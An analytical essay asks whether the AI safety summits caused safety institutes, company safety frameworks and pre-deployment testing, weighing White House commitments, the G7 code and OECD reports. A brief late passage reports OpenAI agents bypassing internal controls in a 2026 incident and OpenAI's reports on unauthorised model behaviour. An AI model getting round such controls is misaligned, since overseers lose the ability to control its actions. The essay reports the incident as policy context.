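# Did the AI Safety Summits Create AI Safety Institutes, Company Safety Frameworks and Pre-Deployment Testing?

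## The AI summits and how to test what they caused

The AI summits are a series of intergovernmental meetings on artificial intelligence. The first took place at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023, and others followed in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. The series initially focused on the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and later expanded to include jobs, culture, investment and development.

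Around the time of the first two summits, governments began to set up AI safety institutes, technical bodies that test and study advanced models, usually without any power to regulate. Companies published safety frameworks, in which they state which dangerous capabilities they will test for and what they will do if a model has them. Some companies also agreed to pre-deployment testing, which lets a government body examine a model before its public release. Accounts of the summits often list all of this among their results. The summits may have led to these changes, but other efforts were pushing in the same direction in the same months. From July 2023 AI companies made voluntary safety promises to the White House, the G7 was drafting a code of conduct for developers (the Hiroshima Process), the EU was negotiating its AI Act, and some companies were preparing their own policies.

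### Four summits

Rishi Sunak, then the UK's prime minister, announced the first summit on 7 June 2023, during a visit to Washington. In the UK government's press release, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he invited countries, technology companies and researchers to agree on ways to evaluate and monitor the most significant risks from AI. Officials published five objectives on 4 September, a discussion paper on the risks of frontier AI on 25 October, and a survey of safety practices on 27 October. Seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) published safety policies the same day as the survey. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) put attendance at about 150 people from governments, industry, universities and civil society.

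On the first day, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. The declaration says the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and singles out cybersecurity and biotechnology. Their agenda was to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop risk-based policies in each country, which could differ with national law and circumstances. They also encouraged developers to be open about their plans to measure and mitigate harmful capabilities.

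The declaration does not mention the institutes. The closest it comes is a reference to developing "relevant public sector capability". It also does not promise to let governments test models. That promise came from a smaller meeting on the second day. According to the chair's statement of that session, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the leaders of ten countries and the EU met ten AI developers, counting Google and Google DeepMind separately. The group, which did not include China, agreed a plan for state-led testing of the next generation of models before release. The UK launched its AI Safety Institute the same day, one day after US vice-president Kamala Harris, speaking in London, had announced an American one. The countries present also backed a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. "Bletchley" therefore refers to several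 outputs with different memberships, and a causal claim that holds for one may not hold for another.

Participants also suggested going much further. Several said that voluntary promises would eventually need legal force. Others suggested that developers might have to prove a model safe before deploying it, or that governments might test models early in training. They left these ideas for later summits.

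South Korea and the UK co-hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, a "mini summit" with leaders on video and ministers in Seoul. In the Seoul commitments, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit. President Yoon Suk Yeol added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda, which some critics thought diluted the safety focus that had set Bletchley apart from other AI diplomacy. Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson saw some merit in this criticism in *The AI Seoul Summit*, an assessment for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. They still thought the event mattered, because Japan, South Korea and Canada had by then announced AI safety institutes, and ten countries plus the EU signed a statement of intent to link them in a network.

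France renamed its event the AI Action Summit. French officials told CSIS in 2024 that safety would be one of five topics, and it was. Down To Earth's *AI Summit 2025* (2025) lists the five as public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. In the final statement (Office of the Prime Minister of Canada, 2025), participants from over 100 countries put the public interest, digital divides and the UN's development goals first. Down To Earth counted 58 signatory countries, including China, though other reports give a higher number. The United States and the United Kingdom, home to the first two safety institutes, did not sign.

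India's AI Impact Summit continued in the same direction. The declaration, as published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), organised cooperation under seven "chakras", or pillars, beginning with human capital and wider access. Secure and trusted AI was another. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism*, a news summary, reports that the chief executives of Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic were in New Delhi, as was the American official Michael Kratsios. One participant found the Chinese almost entirely absent because the dates overlapped with Chinese New Year, but both the US and China endorsed the declaration. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described the week as strong on investment and weaker on binding commitments. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported endorsements from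 86 countries and two international organisations, and a later count in *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, on the Indian government information site Vikaspedia, gave 91 in all. Daily Sabah found no concrete commitments in the text, only voluntary initiatives, including one to pool research capabilities.

The agenda could shift this easily because each host writes the programme and the series has no permanent secretariat. The shift helps in working out what the summits caused. From February 2025 the summits did much less to promote institutes and frameworks, so whatever kept them going after that date probably came mostly from elsewhere.

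### Who gets the credit

*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a policy memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, takes the most generous view of the summits. It attributes the early achievements of the series to its format, its regular schedule and its ability to secure commitments from governments and industry. It lists those achievements as the Bletchley Declaration, the Seoul commitments and Bengio's report. A looser list a little later in the memo adds the national institutes, "including in the UK and US".

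Velasco and colleagues also suggested how the summits had influenced companies and governments. A regular calendar meant that work promised at one summit could be due at the next, as when companies promised in Seoul to bring frameworks to Paris. The presence of heads of state encouraged companies to give safety more priority, and the gatherings "empowered internal safety teams at AI companies". This last mechanism is plausible but would leave very few public traces, so an example would have helped, and they gave none. They said openly that the memo was a practical guide for decision-makers, not an academic study, and representatives of earlier summits' organisers had taken part in the workshop behind it. They did not ask what would have happened without the summits. That omission hardly matters for the declaration, which could not have been issued without a summit, but it matters a great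 deal for the institutes, which might have been created anyway.

Others credited the summit on similar grounds. Michael Frank, in CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, called the launch of the British and American institutes one of its major tangible outcomes, citing as evidence that both governments made their announcements during the summit. Gill (2023), in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, a comment for the Institute for Government in London, gave slightly stronger evidence. He wrote that two weeks before the summit, the package of announcements would have looked like the upper end of what was plausible, which suggests that the outcome was not obvious to every well-placed observer. But Gill was judging what the summit might announce, and officials could have settled the plans months earlier without outsiders knowing.

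Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, claimed less for the summits. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, gave them three purposes: to share evidence across international divides, to provide "a venue and 'hook' for state announcements", and to serve as a forum where governments harmonise their rules and strike agreements with companies. His example of the hook was President Biden's executive order on AI, which the US issued on 30 October 2023, two days before Bletchley opened. A hook affects the date and audience of an announcement but not its content. Elsewhere in the paper, Belfield attributed the emerging system of testing and reporting to governments' fear that new models would help people build cyber-weapons or even biological weapons, rather than to the summits.

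Belfield also co-wrote the Oxford memo, so these are not two hostile camps, though the memo carries a note that authorship does not imply agreement with every recommendation. A summit could easily have caused one outcome and merely been a convenient place to announce another.

The timing of the executive order can be read in two ways. Part of the British press thought Washington had used the order to upstage the hosts. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, thought a more optimistic country would have seen the smaller power's initiative "acting as a forcing function for the world's superpower". In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, he argued more generally that deadlines, and the need to generate activity for them, matter in bureaucracies, and that Big Tech is as bureaucratic as government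 in this respect. This seems right, and it is mostly a claim about speed. Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, had also emphasised speed before the event, when he hoped for "a catalytic moment for accelerating" the growth of public-sector capacity.

Martin went further and wrote that the alternative to Bletchley was nothing, with AI development continuing without debate. That cannot be correct as stated, because the G7 governments published their code of conduct the same week, after a process they had begun in May.

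The deflationary view is that the institutes, frameworks and tests were coming anyway. The best evidence for it is the UK government's own press release of 7 June. In it, officials recalled that G7 leaders had united behind a shared approach in Hiroshima the month before. Sunak had met the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street in May. An expert taskforce already had £100 million in funding, and dozens of leading experts had just compared the danger from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Money, a public body, access to the laboratories and political alarm were therefore all in place before anyone was invited to the summit.

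This view tends to leave out how far a taskforce is from a permanent institute, or a draft policy from an adopted one. Governments often close taskforces, and a company can leave a policy in draft for a year and then quietly decide that it is too expensive.

### What "caused" could mean

Some of this disagreement is about what "caused" means. People who say that the summits caused the institutes may mean that the institutes wouldn't exist without the summits, that the summits made them come sooner, or just that the summits helped. These claims need different evidence.

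The *counterfactual* is what would have happened had no summit taken place and all else stayed the same. An example is the UK in the spring of 2024 with its taskforce still at work but without the Bletchley summit having happened. In practice, other things would have changed too, because the ministers and civil servants who planned the summit would have spent that time on other work, which might have included drafting a law.

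*Overdetermination* occurs when two or more causes were each enough to produce the outcome. Suppose the White House and the British government both asked a company to publish a safety policy, and either request alone would have been enough. The usual test of a cause is whether the outcome would have happened without it. If either request had been missing, the company would still have published the policy because of the other, so by this test neither request caused it, even though the two together plainly did.

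*Acceleration* means that something that would have happened anyway happened sooner, as when a company publishes a framework in October that it had planned for the following March. The earlier timing matters because a model generation lasts only months, so an institute that opens a year earlier gets to see models it would otherwise have missed.

A *common cause* is a third factor that produces both the supposed cause and the supposed effect. Alarm at new AI models in the spring of 2023 may have led Sunak to call a summit and, separately, led officials in several capitals to fund testing. The summit and the testing would then have arrived together even though neither caused the other.

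An *anticipation effect* is an effect that a planned event has before it takes place, as when a company publishes its policy on 27 October because a summit begins on 1 November.

*Selection* means that those who sign a promise to act tend to be those who already intended to act. For example, a company that has already finished its safety framework might pledge to write one.

Anticipation needs the most care, because the Bletchley summit could have caused policies and institutes that appeared before it opened in November 2023. The summit was announced on 7 June, and its planners knew about it earlier. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both supplied quotations for the announcement, so at least two leading companies knew by then. In *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), a written statement to the UK Parliament on 9 November, ministers said they had used the run-up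 to "work with and encourage" leading companies to publish their safety policies. They described the seven policies of 27 October as a response to the government's own paper. All seven came out that Friday, five days before the summit opened, and the summit is easily the best explanation for the shared date.

Anything that a government or company did between June and October 2023 is therefore a possible effect of the summit. This includes the White House commitments of July and the first version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company published in September. The timing shows only that the summit could have caused these acts. The summit can be ruled out as a cause only for acts that came before its planning began, and even then it might have changed what became of them.

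This also means the fairer comparison is with a world in which nobody planned a summit. Removing only the two days at Bletchley would leave Britain's five months of preparation and the seven policies in place, so the summit would appear to have had no effect on them.

### Promises that ask for little

Political scientists studying treaties encountered the selection problem long before the AI summits. By the 1990s, a number of scholars had noticed that states keep most of the agreements they sign, and some concluded that enforcement could not matter much. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They asked how "deep" the agreements were, meaning how far each one required states to depart from what they would have done without it.

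A shallow agreement requires states to do little they would not have done anyway, so they comply without being threatened. As an agreement gets deeper, each party generally has more to gain by cheating while the others comply, so the punishment for cheating must also grow if the agreement is to hold. If states foresee this and sign mostly shallow agreements, an observer would see excellent compliance and almost no enforcement, as the optimists did, but this would not show that treaties change behaviour. Downs and his co-authors did not need to show that all treaties are shallow to make their point that a compliance rate alone cannot distinguish a treaty that works from one that requires no change.

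Nine years later, an exchange in the *American Political Science Review* examined the question with data. Under Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement, states that accept its obligations must not restrict payments for current transactions such as trade. Beth Simmons had found in 2000 that states which accepted these obligations restricted payments less than others, and she took this as evidence that legal commitment has force. Jana von Stein, in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005), suspected that the accepting states were different to begin with. A government that was ready to open its economy would both sign and comply, and its readiness, which no dataset records, would explain its compliance. Her statistical model allowed unobserved factors of this kind to influence both the signing and the behaviour afterwards. Once she had accounted for them, the commitment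 itself did little to constrain states.

Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied in the same issue with *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*. They accepted that selection was a real problem, but argued that a treaty can both screen and constrain, so evidence of screening doesn't rule out constraint. They also thought von Stein's model relied on strong statistical assumptions. They instead matched states that had accepted Article VIII with states that had not but were similar on measured characteristics, and in that comparison the commitment still made a difference. However, matching can balance only measured characteristics, and von Stein was concerned about unmeasured ones. It's hard to say which side was right, but both agreed that a raw comparison of signers with non-signers is misleading.

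Most of this carries over to voluntary promises by companies. A company that already had a published framework in May 2024 had to change very little when it promised at Seoul to publish one, so its later compliance is almost no evidence that the promise had an effect. For a signatory with no framework and no plan to write one, the same promise was deep, because it required work the company had not planned to do. The most informative evidence is therefore whether signatories of this second kind published at all, how close to the deadline they did so, and whether similar companies that never signed did the same. Governments also did some screening, since they decided which companies to invite and which to encourage.

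Other parts of the comparison with Article VIII fit badly. Scholars of Article VIII could compare many states over decades, but sixteen companies with a deadline nine months away are too few, over too short a period, for any kind of matching. The IMF has staff who monitor exchange restrictions, while a company that breaks a summit promise faces criticism from journalists, its own employees and perhaps a minister. The companies also promised something easier. Removing currency controls exposes a government to economic pressure, but a company can publish a framework that commits it to almost nothing and still claim to have complied, so the content of the frameworks matters at least as much as their number.

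The reply by Simmons and Hopkins also applies to companies. A firm that would have written a framework anyway might, a few years later and under commercial pressure, want to drop it, but may find this awkward after promising it in front of governments. So even if selection explains why the firm signed, signing may still have affected what it did later.

### Tracing a single decision

With so few cases, the workable method is what political scientists call *process tracing*, which historians and detectives also use. The researcher reconstructs the steps between a supposed cause and an outcome, and asks at each step what evidence each rival explanation predicts. Pieces of evidence differ in what they can show, and two kinds of test, named by the political scientist Stephen Van Evera, are especially useful here.

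A *hoop test* is a condition that an explanation must meet to remain plausible. Failing the test nearly rules the explanation out, but passing adds little support. If the summit caused a company to write a safety policy, whoever made the decision must have known that a summit was coming. A decision made in the winter of 2022 fails this test. A decision made in August 2023 passes, but so does everything else that AI companies decided that month. Rival explanations must also pass hoop tests. For example, the White House commitments cannot explain the conduct of a company that had never heard of them.

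Passing a *smoking-gun test* strongly supports an explanation, while failing it weakens the explanation only slightly. For example, an internal message moving publication forward from January "so that we have something for Bletchley" would be strong evidence that the summit sped up publication. Companies seldom release messages like that, so the lack of one is weak evidence that none exists.

The ministers' statement of 9 November is weaker evidence than it looks that the summit produced the seven company policies. The ministers belonged to the government that had hosted the summit, so they had every reason to present the policies as a response to British encouragement, whether or not it had made much difference. The shared date is better evidence, since seven competitors do not publish on the same day by accident, but it supports only an effect on timing, and maybe on format. Anthropic had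 already published its own framework in September, so for that company at least, the summit cannot be the reason a policy existed in late October, unless anticipation of the summit was already having an effect in September.

### A worked example, with invented numbers

Bayes' rule is a way to calculate how much a piece of evidence should change an opinion. The figures below are made up to show the arithmetic and are not estimates.

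Let N be the claim that the summit was necessary for some company's safety policy, meaning that without the summit the company would not have published one by the end of 2024. We start undecided, giving N a probability of 0.5. Now suppose we find evidence E, a nearly complete draft of the policy from March 2023, before the company knew of any summit.

How likely was E if N is true? Companies do draft things that they never publish, and perhaps the summit was what got this one out of the drawer. Say 0.3. If N is false and the company was going to publish anyway, an early draft is what one would expect. Say 0.8. Then

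P(N | E) = (0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.15 / 0.55 ≈ 0.27.

The draft lowers the probability that the summit was necessary from a half to a little over a quarter. People tend to lower it to zero when they find that something "already existed", which is further than this evidence justifies. The draft affects the probability only through the ratio of the two likelihoods (0.3 to 0.8, or 0.375). Evidence that was equally likely either way would leave the probability unchanged, however vivid it was.

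We can account for anticipation with the same two numbers. If the draft dated from August 2023 instead of March, the company would have known about the summit, and officials might already have been asking for a document. A draft would then be quite likely even if the summit was necessary, so the 0.3 rises to 0.7 and the 0.8 stays the same. The probability that the summit was necessary becomes 0.35 / 0.75, or about 0.47. That is close to the 0.5 we started with, so the August draft is almost no evidence either way.

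The starting probability matters too. Someone who began at 0.8 in favour of the summit would fall only to 0.6 on seeing the March draft, and could reasonably still believe the summit was the cause. Another mistake is to count evidence twice. A former employee's memory of the March draft is the same evidence as the draft itself. Anyone who treats it as an independent observation with the same likelihoods will end at about 0.12, with far more confidence than the record supports.

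N is a claim only about necessity. N can have a low probability even when there is a high probability that the summit brought the policy forward by six months or made it longer and more specific. Each of these effects needs its own hypothesis and pair of likelihoods.

### Four questions for each case

For an actual institution or practice nobody has likelihoods to two decimal places. Four questions do much the same job in words.

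A *precursor* is something that existed before anyone planned the summit, such as a budget, a staff or a finished draft from before the spring of 2023. It is evidence that the summit wasn't necessary, and the evidence is stronger when more of the eventual institute, framework or testing was already in place. A taskforce with £100 million counts for more than a speech about the importance of safety, because the taskforce is already a good part of an institute.

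Useful evidence of the summit's influence is a specific change in the record, such as a deadline that someone moved, a clause that first appears in a summit text, or a signatory that acted after showing no sign that it would. An announcement made at the summit is weak evidence because the hook account also predicts it.

A rival cause, such as the White House or the G7, must have been able to produce the outcome in roughly the same form and by roughly the same date, not just have been active at the time. For example, a code of conduct without a testing body behind it would not have given any government access to an unreleased model, and an American policy would not by itself have created an institute in London.

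*Persistence*, meaning whether something lasted after the summits turned away from frontier safety, is the hardest of the four to interpret. If an institute kept growing after Paris, something other than the summits was sustaining it, most likely a ministry, a law or the companies' own interest. But it could still owe its creation entirely to Bletchley, because institutions acquire staff, budgets and defenders that can keep them going for years. Disappearance is ambiguous too, since a change of government can close an office that never depended on a summit.

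## The White House commitments and the G7 code of conduct

Before the Bletchley summit, governments had tried twice to get safety promises from AI developers. In July 2023, seven companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. On 30 October, two days before the summit, the G7 governments published a code of conduct and asked developers to follow it. These two texts are the closest evidence available of what governments could obtain without an AI summit. They are an imperfect comparison because the officials who finished them knew the summit was coming, but they do show what other efforts produced in the same months.

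### Seven companies at the White House

The American effort began before Sunak announced his summit. In May 2023 President Biden and Vice-President Harris met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the White House held a second meeting, on cybersecurity, at the companies' request. The effort could also build on a voluntary framework for managing AI risk, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology had released six months before the commitments, according to *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) by EPIC, an American privacy group.

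On 21 July Biden brought in Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI to announce the commitments. That day's White House fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), said the administration was also drafting an executive order and would pursue bipartisan legislation. The companies therefore had reasons to sign that were unrelated to a summit in England. With regulation being planned, they may have hoped to shape the rules or to show that none were needed.

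The fact sheet does mention the summit. Officials wrote that they wanted the commitments to "support and complement" the Hiroshima Process, the British summit and India's chairmanship of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental forum. They had consulted 20 governments, including the British and the Japanese. The summit therefore passes a hoop test as a possible cause, because the White House knew about it by July, but the mention is little evidence beyond that. *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), which sets out the commitments in full, does not refer to a summit. Its only international plan is for "a strong international code of conduct", which the G7 later wrote. Given the May meetings and the prospect of legislation, the summit probably did little to bring about the commitments.

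Some of the eight promises were fairly specific. The companies agreed to have their own staff and outside experts red-team their models, which means deliberately attacking them to find out what harm they could do. They would pay particular attention to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, control of physical systems, models that copy themselves, and bias. They also agreed to "work toward" sharing information with each other and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to bypass safeguards, and to set up or join a forum to do this.

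Third, the companies promised to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The companies said they would give access only to employees who needed it, store unreleased weights securely and run a programme to detect insider threats. Their remaining promises were to reward outsiders who report flaws, mark AI-generated audio and images with watermarks or similar labels, publish reports on significant new models, research societal risks, and use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

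The commitments had a large gap in scope. Promises about particular models applied only to those more powerful overall than GPT-4, Claude 2 and everything else then released, so the companies did not have to test or report on anything they were already selling.

Eight more firms joined on 12 September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the promises a "bridge to government action". *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that officials also changed the scope for this round to cover any model more powerful than the signing company's own best. Under the July wording, a company behind the frontier could have signed and never built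 a model that the commitments covered. Apple joined in July 2024. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) said that Biden's executive order of October 2023 had built on the commitments.

### From Hiroshima to a code

The G7 leaders started their own process in Hiroshima in May 2023. They told ministers to set up a working group for "discussions on generative AI by the end of this year", according to Gulf Today's *G7 calls for responsible use of generative artificial intelligence* (2023). They published their communiqué on 20 May, 18 days before Sunak announced his summit.

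That makes a good case that the G7 acted independently of the summit, though a defender of the summit could answer that the leaders had asked only for discussions. Ministers committed to writing a code in a G7 (2023) statement of 7 September, three months after Sunak announced the summit. By then Britain, a G7 member, was well into its preparations for Bletchley.

The wording suggests that Washington was the main source. Most of the ministers' ten draft principles follow the White House list closely. Under both texts, developers should report "capabilities, limitations and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". The resemblance is even stronger in the finished code, the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, where the passage on insider threats repeats the White House's comparison with a company's "most valuable intellectual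 property and trade secrets". Inflection AI, which had signed the White House commitments in July, welcomed the code in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* for building on those commitments and extending them beyond the United States.

Much of the G7 code of conduct came from the White House commitments. People who argue that the institutes and frameworks were coming anyway often list the two as separate drivers, which counts some of the evidence twice. If the White House had done nothing that summer, the G7 would have had to write its own list and might not have finished by October.

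In their statement of 30 October (G7, 2023), the leaders welcomed the guiding principles and the code, called on developers to commit to them and said they looked forward to the summit later that week. The summit may have affected this date. The ministers had given themselves until the end of the year to complete a wider policy framework, and they endorsed it on 1 December, as Habuka and Socol de la Osa record in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*. The code came out a month earlier, in the same week as Bletchley, and it seems that governments wanted something finished before they met. But the summit could have brought the code forward by at most about two months, and none of these documents mentions a change of date.

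### What the two texts left out

In a safety framework, developers make conditional promises about what they will do "as their models become more capable" (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, *International AI Safety Report*). The framework therefore needs capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company has to act, and a planned response for each.

Suppose a company tests a new model in early 2024 and finds that it would be of real help to someone making a biological weapon. The White House commitments require the company to run the test and to publish its safety evaluations as far as it responsibly can, but they still allow it to release the model. Under the G7 code, the company should apply "appropriate mitigation" and should not deploy systems in ways that "pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights". The provision on substantial risks is the closest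 either text comes to a threshold, and the company decides what counts as substantial.

| Element | White House commitments | G7 code | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Yes, by staff and outside experts | Yes, with nuclear risks and models that train other models added | Yes |
| Capability thresholds | None | None, only a general warning against "substantial risks" | Levels the company sets in advance |
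| Response when a model crosses one | None | "Appropriate" mitigation | Measures the company sets in advance |
| Publication | A report on each significant new model, including safety procedures | A report on each significant new model, plus risk management policies | The policy itself |
| Deadline | None | None | The Paris summit, for companies that signed at Seoul |

The G7 code went further than the White House commitments on what companies should publish. Its fifth action is to "develop, implement and disclose" policies on governance and risk management, and the ministers had a version of this in their September draft. The White House list has a narrower version, in which companies promise to disclose their red-teaming and safety procedures in their reports on new models. So the G7 was working on a request that AI companies publish a risk policy well before the November summit. A safety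 framework would easily satisfy this request, but so would a general statement of governance arrangements and a privacy notice, because the G7 counted privacy policies too. Without the summits, more companies might have published something called a risk policy, but it is much less clear that the policies would have contained thresholds.

Neither text gave governments a right to test models. In the White House commitments, the outside testers were "independent domain experts", and the companies promised only to engage closely with governments. The G7 asked developers to share evaluation reports with public authorities "as appropriate". At Bletchley, ten countries and the EU backed a plan for state-led testing, which went further than either text.

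The two texts also created no public body that could have done the testing. Japan led the G7's Hiroshima Process, but *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes Japan's institute, like the first two, as heavily influenced by the British process that led to the Bletchley summit.

### The OECD reports

In the code, the G7 governments also promised to propose ways of monitoring whether developers followed it. According to the G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024), in March 2024 the governments turned to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries that collects data and sets standards. Twenty organisations in ten countries took part in a trial that summer, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued report on the pilot phase of the application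 of Hiroshima Process*. The OECD launched the finished reporting framework on 7 February 2025 and published the first reports in April, almost a year and a half after the code.

The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* lists the first 19 organisations to report, which included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, several large Japanese companies and a Korean preparatory school. Amazon followed in October, and there were 25 reports by the end of the year. OECD analysts (2025) concluded from the early reports that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risk. This may well be true, but the organisations reported voluntarily on their own practices, and the OECD notes on its list of reports that it does not review or verify what they submit.

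The G7's process also made use of the summits. The OECD officially launched the framework at the Paris summit, according to the OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI*, and it co-hosted an event on the framework in New Delhi in February 2026, the month of the summit there. Belfield's description of a summit as a hook for announcements fits both occasions. But the G7 had commissioned the work long before and would presumably have found another venue.

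In France, Alliancy's *Hiroshima AI cherche encore ses locuteurs pour devenir un standard mondial* called the first year's record modest in its coverage of the launch of version 2.0. OECD (2026) staff designed the new version to be simpler, with separate questions for organisations that build models, those that build applications and those that only use them, and hoped to attract small and medium-sized firms in particular. More than 50 organisations pledged to report.

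By the end of November 2026 the OECD had listed 35 new reports, 31 of them published on 2 October. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had reported again, and Google probably had too, though the entry that seems to be Google's has no name on it. The newcomers included RATP, which runs the Paris metro. Amazon and the French developer Mistral had pledged to use the new version, but neither appeared among the new reports. No entry in either round carries the name of Meta, xAI or Apple.

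The Hiroshima Process has therefore continued after the summits stopped focusing on frontier safety, and it has more participants now than in its first year. Most of that growth has come from firms that do not build frontier models, so the process has broadened much as the summits did. Companies still report on their practices, and they can do so fully without promising to stop at any point.

### Scoring the White House promises

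Wang and colleagues checked whether companies had kept their White House commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and applied them to all 16 signatories, for a total of 480 judgements. Two of the researchers made every judgement independently, agreed on 75.6% of them, and settled the rest with their co-authors. A company earned a point only if its own publications, up to 31 December 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described; the researchers did not count leaks, press reports or outside analysis.

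The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 of the 16 scored nothing. (One passage in the paper puts this average at 22.9%, which does not fit the individual scores.)

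A company that scored zero here may still protect its weights, because only the promise on public reports obliged anyone to publish, and a firm may have good reasons to keep quiet about its defences. Some points were very easy to earn. Fourteen companies got full marks for watermarking, many of them because they made no audio or image models to watermark. All 16 earned the point for reporting what their models can do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. That promise was shallow in the sense used by Downs and colleagues, since a company selling a model already has to tell customers what the model does.

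In the study, only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with government. Both did so through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute, which did not exist when they made the commitment, direct access to their models. Other companies may have shared information privately, but there is no public record of this commitment producing anything until the government had a body able to receive the information. This is the best evidence in the study that the White House commitments were not enough on their own to change companies' conduct, at least on government testing.

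The study cannot show how much the commitments as a whole changed what companies did, because Wang and colleagues had no scores from before July 2023 and no comparison group of companies that never signed. They recommended that future signatories report what they had done, partly so that outsiders could tell whether the promises had made any difference. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed in September averaged 45%, though both groups had more than 15 months to act on the commitments. Wang and colleagues suspected that the first group's practices simply fitted the promises better, which would make the gap a result of selection rather than of signing early.

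The six highest scorers were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, the same month they promised the White House they would "establish or join a forum". The promise may have led to the Forum, or the companies may have already been setting it up when they made the promise.

The scores give a rough upper limit on what the White House commitments would have achieved alone. By the end of 2024 the signatories had also been through two AI summits and an executive order, and some had published safety frameworks, which Wang and colleagues counted as evidence where relevant. Even so, the average score was 53%. The White House commitments alone would probably not have produced a higher one, unless the summits somehow distracted companies from keeping them. This limit applies only to what companies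 made public, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that the July commitments were already enough and the summits added nothing of substance.

The commitments were still in place when Wang and colleagues published, although the executive order had been revoked. But nobody had ever set up a way to monitor the commitments, so keeping them was little burden.

### Another voluntary accord

In September 2026 the White House obtained a new voluntary accord on AI, again outside any AI summit but in very different circumstances from those of 2023. The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026) describes growing scrutiny of the leading developers since July, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had bypassed internal controls in an incident involving the software platform Hugging Face. Dario Amodei had proposed slowing AI development, and Sam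 Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI backed him, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia argued for continuing to move quickly. President Trump dismissed warnings that AI threatens human existence.

The same month, OpenAI began to publish regular reports on unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models, starting with six cases. It had acknowledged some earlier incidents only after outsiders made them public. No summit was involved here either. Embarrassment and press attention seem to have been enough to produce the new practice, an explanation that is easy to miss when considering only the influence of governments.

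The accord is evidence that a government can still collect promises directly from companies, even under a president who does not share the fears behind them. It is weaker evidence about what the White House would have obtained in 2023 and 2024 without the summits, because by 2026 the industry already had years of practice in making such promises. According to Bengio and colleagues, at least 12 companies had safety frameworks by November 2025, and some of those companies had promised them at Seoul.

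## The UK AI Safety Institute

Britain launched the institute at Bletchley on 2 November 2023. Its chair, advisory board and first researchers came from an existing taskforce, which the government had named in March and funded in April, before Sunak announced the summit.

The taskforce's main purpose was initially to help Britain build and use AI. It became a safety body only over the following six months, while the government was preparing for the Bletchley summit. The early funding therefore doesn't explain why the taskforce turned to safety or why the government made it permanent.

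### A taskforce for building and using AI

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. A month later the AI Council, a group of outside experts who advised the government, sent ministers a memo urging them to quickly build national capability in foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind such chatbots. *The UK foundation models opportunity* (Lawrence, Goldstaub and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up briefing in April 2023, listed seven things this capability should provide. The first was a "proving ground" for rigorous testing of what the models could and could not do. Others included economic growth, use in public services, open research and national security. Government advisers were therefore asking for state-backed testing about two months before Sunak announced a summit.

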